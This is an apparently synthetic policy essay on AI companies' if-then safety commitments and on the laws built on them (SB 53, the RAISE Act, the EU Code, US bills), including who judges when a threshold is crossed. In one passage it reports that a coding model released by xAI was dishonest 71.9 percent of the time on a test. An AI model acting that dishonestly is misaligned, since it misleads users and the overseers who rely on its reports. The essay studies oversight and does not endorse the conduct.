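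The people or bodies with the best access tend to be the least independent. A company officer can read every test result but has colleagues waiting to release the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has no commercial interest in a release, but it ran out of time to finish testing Astra.

An outside evaluator can have both good access and expertise, as METR has shown, but the company can currently withdraw that access. An evaluator that depends on one client for most of its income also has a reason to reach conclusions the client likes. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by requiring the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers and by barring reviewers with a financial interest in the company. A commitment could also fix the evaluator's term and funding in advance, so that the company couldn't end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

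Only a regulator could compel access from outside the company and order it to stop. But a regulator might lack the staff to evaluate a new model quickly, and a government may want its own country's developers to stay ahead. Some of the bills before the US Congress in 2026 would let the government decide whether a trigger has been reached. Amodei also wants legislation to cover auditing and embedded evaluators.

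A drafter who can't wait for a law doesn't have to hand over all four powers at once. The company can keep writing the thresholds and running most of the tests, since it knows its models best. The most useful power to hand over is interpreting the results, because a company that keeps it can decide that even a well-written threshold hasn't been reached.

The default when evidence is unclear matters as much as who decides. If an outside evaluator must prove that a model has reached the threshold, ambiguous evidence favours the company. The commitment could instead require the safeguards unless the evaluator confirms, by a fixed date, that the model is below the threshold. Vague wording and missing data would then count against release, so the company would have a reason to write clear thresholds and share its evidence.

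This arrangement would sometimes delay a harmless model. An evaluator who gets no credit for a successful release may be too cautious, just as a company may be too eager to go ahead. The clause could let the company appeal to a second evaluator and require both evaluators to publish their conclusions. The safeguards would stay in place during the appeal.

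## Turning company commitments into shared rules and law

A company that keeps its if-then commitment cannot make its rivals do the same, and it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes too burdensome. The people who designed these commitments expected both problems and wanted voluntary policies to lead to rules for every developer. Karnofsky suggested roughly when that might happen.

### The planned sequence

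The Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024 included an example timeline. For the first one to two years, more companies would publish voluntary commitments, perhaps joined by governments and civil society groups. Companies with existing commitments would learn which tests and safeguards were practical. The emphasis would then move to formal industry standards and outside audits. Once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", governments could write regulations based on the commitments that had worked.

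Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep risks low for long. He wrote that companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities, and that dangerous capabilities would get cheaper, so more developers would have them, including some that had made no such promises. He concluded that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. But in 2024 he thought it was probably too early for a law to require specific commitments.

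Paul Christiano, who developed many of the ideas behind responsible scaling policies, argued in 2023 that they were no substitute for regulation. He expected that some developers would not adopt them and that nobody would properly supervise those that did. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold but could still leave more danger than the public should accept. He also thought a government that shared his estimate of the risk would already require extra protections before developers trained larger models, or limit how fast their training compute could grow. He supported voluntary policies partly because he believed they made such regulation more likely, and said he would otherwise have had significant reservations.

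One critic replied that companies would get governments to enforce the companies' own scheme, which would give people a false sense of safety. By late 2026 there was some evidence on both predictions about what the voluntary policies would lead to.

| Step | When Karnofsky thought it might start | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More voluntary commitments | Straight away | Twelve companies had published frameworks, and four of the leading ones had weakened their promises to pause |
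| Industry standards and outside audits | September 2025 to September 2026 | Work on shared standards had begun, and a few outsiders reviewed models by agreement with the companies |
| Regulation based on proven practice | About September 2026 | The EU had published its Code in July 2025, and California and New York had passed laws by the end of that year |

The laws came before the standards and audits that were supposed to inform them, so lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany had little to build on except the companies' own frameworks.

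### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

The largest set of voluntary promises dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also required the companies to explain how they had chosen these thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and consult trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.

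The companies also promised that they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The text made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful, so Anthropic's removal of its general pause commitment in 2026 is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. A defender of the removal could answer that each company defines "intolerable" for itself and may consider its rivals in doing so. Every signatory could make the same argument, which makes the promise much weaker than it sounds.

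Four more companies signed later, for a total of twenty. By December 2025 twelve of them had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those twelve were among the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

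The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still found no full framework at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai), though both had signed in Seoul. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. As Christiano predicted, voluntary policies have not reached everyone, and some of the companies without a full framework are important.

METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither. These counts included Anthropic's old policy, so they fell to at most eight and seven when Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute then reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally. Without Anthropic and those three companies, five frameworks have a condition for halting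 deployment (Naver, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) and four have one for halting development (Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA). None of these seven companies makes the most capable models.

Counting commitments also means grouping very different clauses together. The Abu Dhabi company G42 follows the structure METR recommended in 2023. It must restrict deployment if its misuse safeguards fall short and pause further development if its security falls short. Microsoft says it will pause both deployment and development until its safeguards are adequate for the risk. NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying when that is. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release and can accept any remaining risk.

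Even a precise commitment can fail. In August 2025 xAI made an unusually clear promise to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a coding model. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in such a model because it acts with less supervision. xAI's framework gave no one outside the company the power to decide whether the limit applied.

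### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks tie a company's safeguards to what other developers do. Depending on the wording, such a clause can pull standards down or up.

| Company | What the clause says | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Down |
| Meta | It stops development if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and it cannot reduce the risk | Down |
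| Google DeepMind | It may judge its security adequate if this matches the security of models with similar capabilities | Towards whatever others do |
| Anthropic | It will make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards at similar cost | Up |

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's clause depend on what rivals' models can do, even though the clause doesn't mention rivals. If another company's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, and Meta can argue that the duty to stop does not apply.

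Suppose three companies have filters that stop 80, 95 and 99 percent of attacks. If a clause lets each company drop to the level of the weakest filter, all three can end up at 80 percent, whereas if each must match the strongest, all three end up at 99. Companies with equally good intentions could end up at either level, so drafters should check carefully which standard such a clause sets.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. GovAI called the promise a valuable addition that supports a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to copy it. Strong evidence may be hard to get, because companies keep many security details secret to avoid helping thieves. Cheap safeguards will spread most easily under this rule, but filters for biological weapons had started to spread without it. The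 rule does least for expensive measures, such as security against state hackers, where companies have the strongest reason to wait for each other.

Outside evaluators could help with the first condition by confidentially comparing companies' safeguards and reporting which are stronger. Only a rule that applies to everyone can do much about the second condition.

### Standards without a standard-setter

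Karnofsky's middle step was to produce shared standards that an auditor could apply to any company. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one attempt, called Appia, which aims to make companies' safety practices work across organisations and countries. Another new body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has begun to build the means for outside checks. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that it could not commit to broader outside review because no well-established organisation existed to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create one by promising to use it.

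Audit requirements would also have created demand for auditors, but lawmakers in California and New York dropped them. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. The final law requires neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also removed third-party audits from its final text.

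Gallagher adds that an audit is of little use if the company has written an easy standard for itself. She compares AI with accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules that US companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a related system, in which the government defines the outcome it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve it. Nobody has yet built either system for AI.

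### What the laws require

The European Union passed its AI Act before the Carnegie paper appeared. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the safety chapter of a Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

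California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
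| Who sets the threshold | The developer, using measurable risk tiers | The developer | The developer, subject to any state rules |
| Who chooses the safeguards | The developer, but they must withstand attack | The developer | The developer, subject to any state rules |
| Must anything stop? | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
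| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 in effect requires large developers to keep their own commitments. Each must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds, but a developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework" can be fined, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A voluntary pause clause therefore becomes a legal duty for any company that includes one in its framework.

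That gives companies a reason to leave it out. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher found it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. No court would enforce Anthropic's more detailed promises, because they were in the Responsible Scaling Policy and not in the document written for the law. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, and says its Preparedness Framework may go further than the law requires.

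A prosecutor would also have to prove that a company had broken its framework. An early test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Adler, found the wording clear.

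Such disputes are likely to be common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a version of the scoring study by Stelling and colleagues, found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. If a law enforces whatever a company wrote, the company can use vague wording as a defence.

The American fines are also small. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. At that revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. The American fine alone would hardly change a decision to release a leading model, though a company may fear the publicity of a state lawsuit more.

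New York's law could become stricter without another vote by the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator has broad power to make and enforce rules under the Act. The regulator might use that power to specify what a threshold must contain. The limits of that power will depend on the text of the Act and probably on the courts.

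The laws have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading US developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, but these companies now publish more about how they handle risk than they did in 2024.

### Does any rule require a pause?

On paper, the EU Code requires companies to pause in some circumstances. It says signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or will foreseeably stop being acceptable soon, the company must take appropriate measures before it goes on. This is the obvious reply to Karnofsky's claim, made in February 2026 while defending Anthropic's new policy, that no rule came close to requiring a pause.

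The difficulty is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so the Code is more demanding for companies that set stricter limits. Two developers might both estimate that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first has set its limit at 0.5 percent and the second at 2 percent, the Code requires the first to stop and lets the second continue.

European regulators can reject a company's answer, however. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses. These powers could keep a model away from European customers, but using them to halt a training run in California would be much harder.

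Karnofsky was wrong about the wording of the Code, which does make going ahead conditional on acceptable risk, but he has been closer to right about its effect. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work later in 2026, they cited security incidents, their own test results and weak filters, and no regulator had ordered them to stop.

In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order cited national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. So a government that wanted to halt a release could do so quickly, without a law written for AI. But such an order is harder for a developer to prepare for than a rule that names the capability and the safeguards in advance.

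### Why lawmakers copied the duty to publish

State lawmakers considered banning the release of dangerous models before they settled for requiring developers to publish their safety policies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, contained a similar ban on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the Act rewritten to follow California's SB 53, which has no such ban.

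One explanation, which Gallagher gives, is that getting anything passed meant working with the industry's existing approach instead of replacing it. Companies could accept a duty to publish because many were already publishing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in its *Public policy agenda* OpenAI supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, praising their emphasis on transparency. The changes to SB 53 during its passage also favoured developers. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and a change that kept risk assessments of models used only inside a company out of public view. New York's fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

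Another explanation is that nobody knew how to write a good duty to stop. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has called SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Companies have had trouble deciding whether their own models had crossed a threshold, which supports this view. A legislature that fixed the biological weapons tripwire in 2024 might have chosen quick tests that the leading models passed long before anyone knew whether the models helped a novice in a laboratory.

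However, a ban on "unreasonable" risk does not need a fixed test, because courts already decide what is reasonable in many other fields. Such a ban leaves developers unsure what they may do, which they understandably dislike. But every version of these laws involves uncertainty, and the versions differ in who bears it. An unclear case can delay the company's product under a duty to stop, while under a duty to publish the company can release the model and the public bears the risk.

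Karnofsky's plan may also have contributed, because he wanted governments to copy practices that had proved workable. By September 2025, companies had shown that they could write frameworks, run tests and build filters, but no leading developer had publicly halted a model's development because it had reached a tripwire. OpenAI's partial halt of Astra came almost a year later. Legislators who copied only what companies had tried would end up with the duty to publish.

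States, like companies, can put themselves at a disadvantage by pausing alone. If California orders a halt, developers elsewhere can carry on, and the state may lose jobs and tax revenue. Christiano similarly warned in 2023 that a pause in the West alone could push AI development into places with looser rules.

The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations, but politics seems to have mattered most. Uncertainty about thresholds explains why even the EU let developers set their own, but not why California's maximum fine fell by 90 percent or why lawmakers dropped audits, which would have reduced the uncertainty. The Commerce Department's order also shows that a government will stop a model on incomplete evidence if it is worried enough.

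On this record, Christiano and his critic were both partly right. The voluntary policies made regulation easier to pass, as Christiano hoped, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. But the American laws mostly enforce what the companies choose to write, which is close to what the critic feared.

### Proposals that would add a duty to stop

In March 2026, by contrast, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. By early December, members of Congress had introduced three major bills that would go much further than the state laws, but none has passed. The newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let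 the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it leaves out or delays |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government power to block a dangerous model | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

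The bills differ most in who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Under a power to block, a release goes ahead unless the government decides the model is dangerous. The MONITOR Act instead keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it. This puts the burden on the developer but can delay a harmless model.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to regulating development as well as release. Its possible limits on the growth of capabilities resemble Christiano's 2023 suggestion that governments cap the growth of training compute. Unlike a tripwire, such a limit applies before anyone has found a dangerous capability. This gives evaluators and security staff more time, but it also slows models that would have turned out to be safe. The 18-month wait is a serious weakness for a law about the pace of development, because OpenAI's models went from no Critical rating to their first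 in far less time.

Anthropic has proposed a "regulatory ladder", in which governments would impose stricter requirements as the risk from AI rises. The proposal keeps the conditional structure of Anthropic's old policy but has governments enforce it, which fits the company's view that one developer can't solve the problem alone. GovAI's reviewers argued that if regulation is the only way to get every company to stop, Anthropic should be doing more to win it.

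National laws would still not cover developers in other countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers that train models above a set amount of compute would come under strict oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Countries that disagree about how near the danger is could still sign, for the same reason Karnofsky thought companies could.

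The treaty specifies what triggers oversight and who can stop work. The second condition is the hard part, because the institutes would have to agree on what counts as unacceptable, and governments would have to accept a decision that halted their own leading company. The compute threshold would also need lowering as training methods improved.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

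This second requirement is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, with the burden of proof on the developer. In an earlier policy paper, OpenAI had similarly asked governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI wrote that meeting such bars should come before increasing capabilities quickly if it had to choose between them.

The November statement leaves out most of what would make the proposal enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to developers that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fairer for the first principle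 than for the second, which could become a real rule if someone supplied the missing parts. The first principle, as written, allows a limit to loosen without a stated rule for when, so it does not restrain developers.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 (e^0.99), meaning its predictions of the next fragment of text were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1, models had begun to solve open mathematical problems.

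Loss has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it before training a model to use tools or carry out long tasks, and unlike a compute threshold, it reflects improvements in training methods. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, so the plan at least outlines both an "if" and a "then".

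But OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different sets of private code. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that their figures therefore can't be compared, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A developer could also meet a limit on loss and still make its models far more capable afterwards. Kaplan's example was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI improved o1 through reinforcement learning after the stage that loss measures. Kaplan warned that capping only the earlier stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

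An outside evaluator could fix the first problem by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text and code. It would have to calculate loss per character, since models split text into fragments of different sizes. The rule could address the second problem by using two triggers, a limit on loss and a set of capability tests on the finished model, and requiring the safeguards as soon as either was met. Kaplan also suggested placing evaluators inside the companies, which would help them check both triggers.

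An enforcer is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that every leading company's call for a pause depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. No company had promised to go first, and none had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. OpenAI's statement includes a possible trigger but still no judge. If the companies want a judge with power over all of them, governments will have to create it, and the bills in Congress come closest to proposing one.
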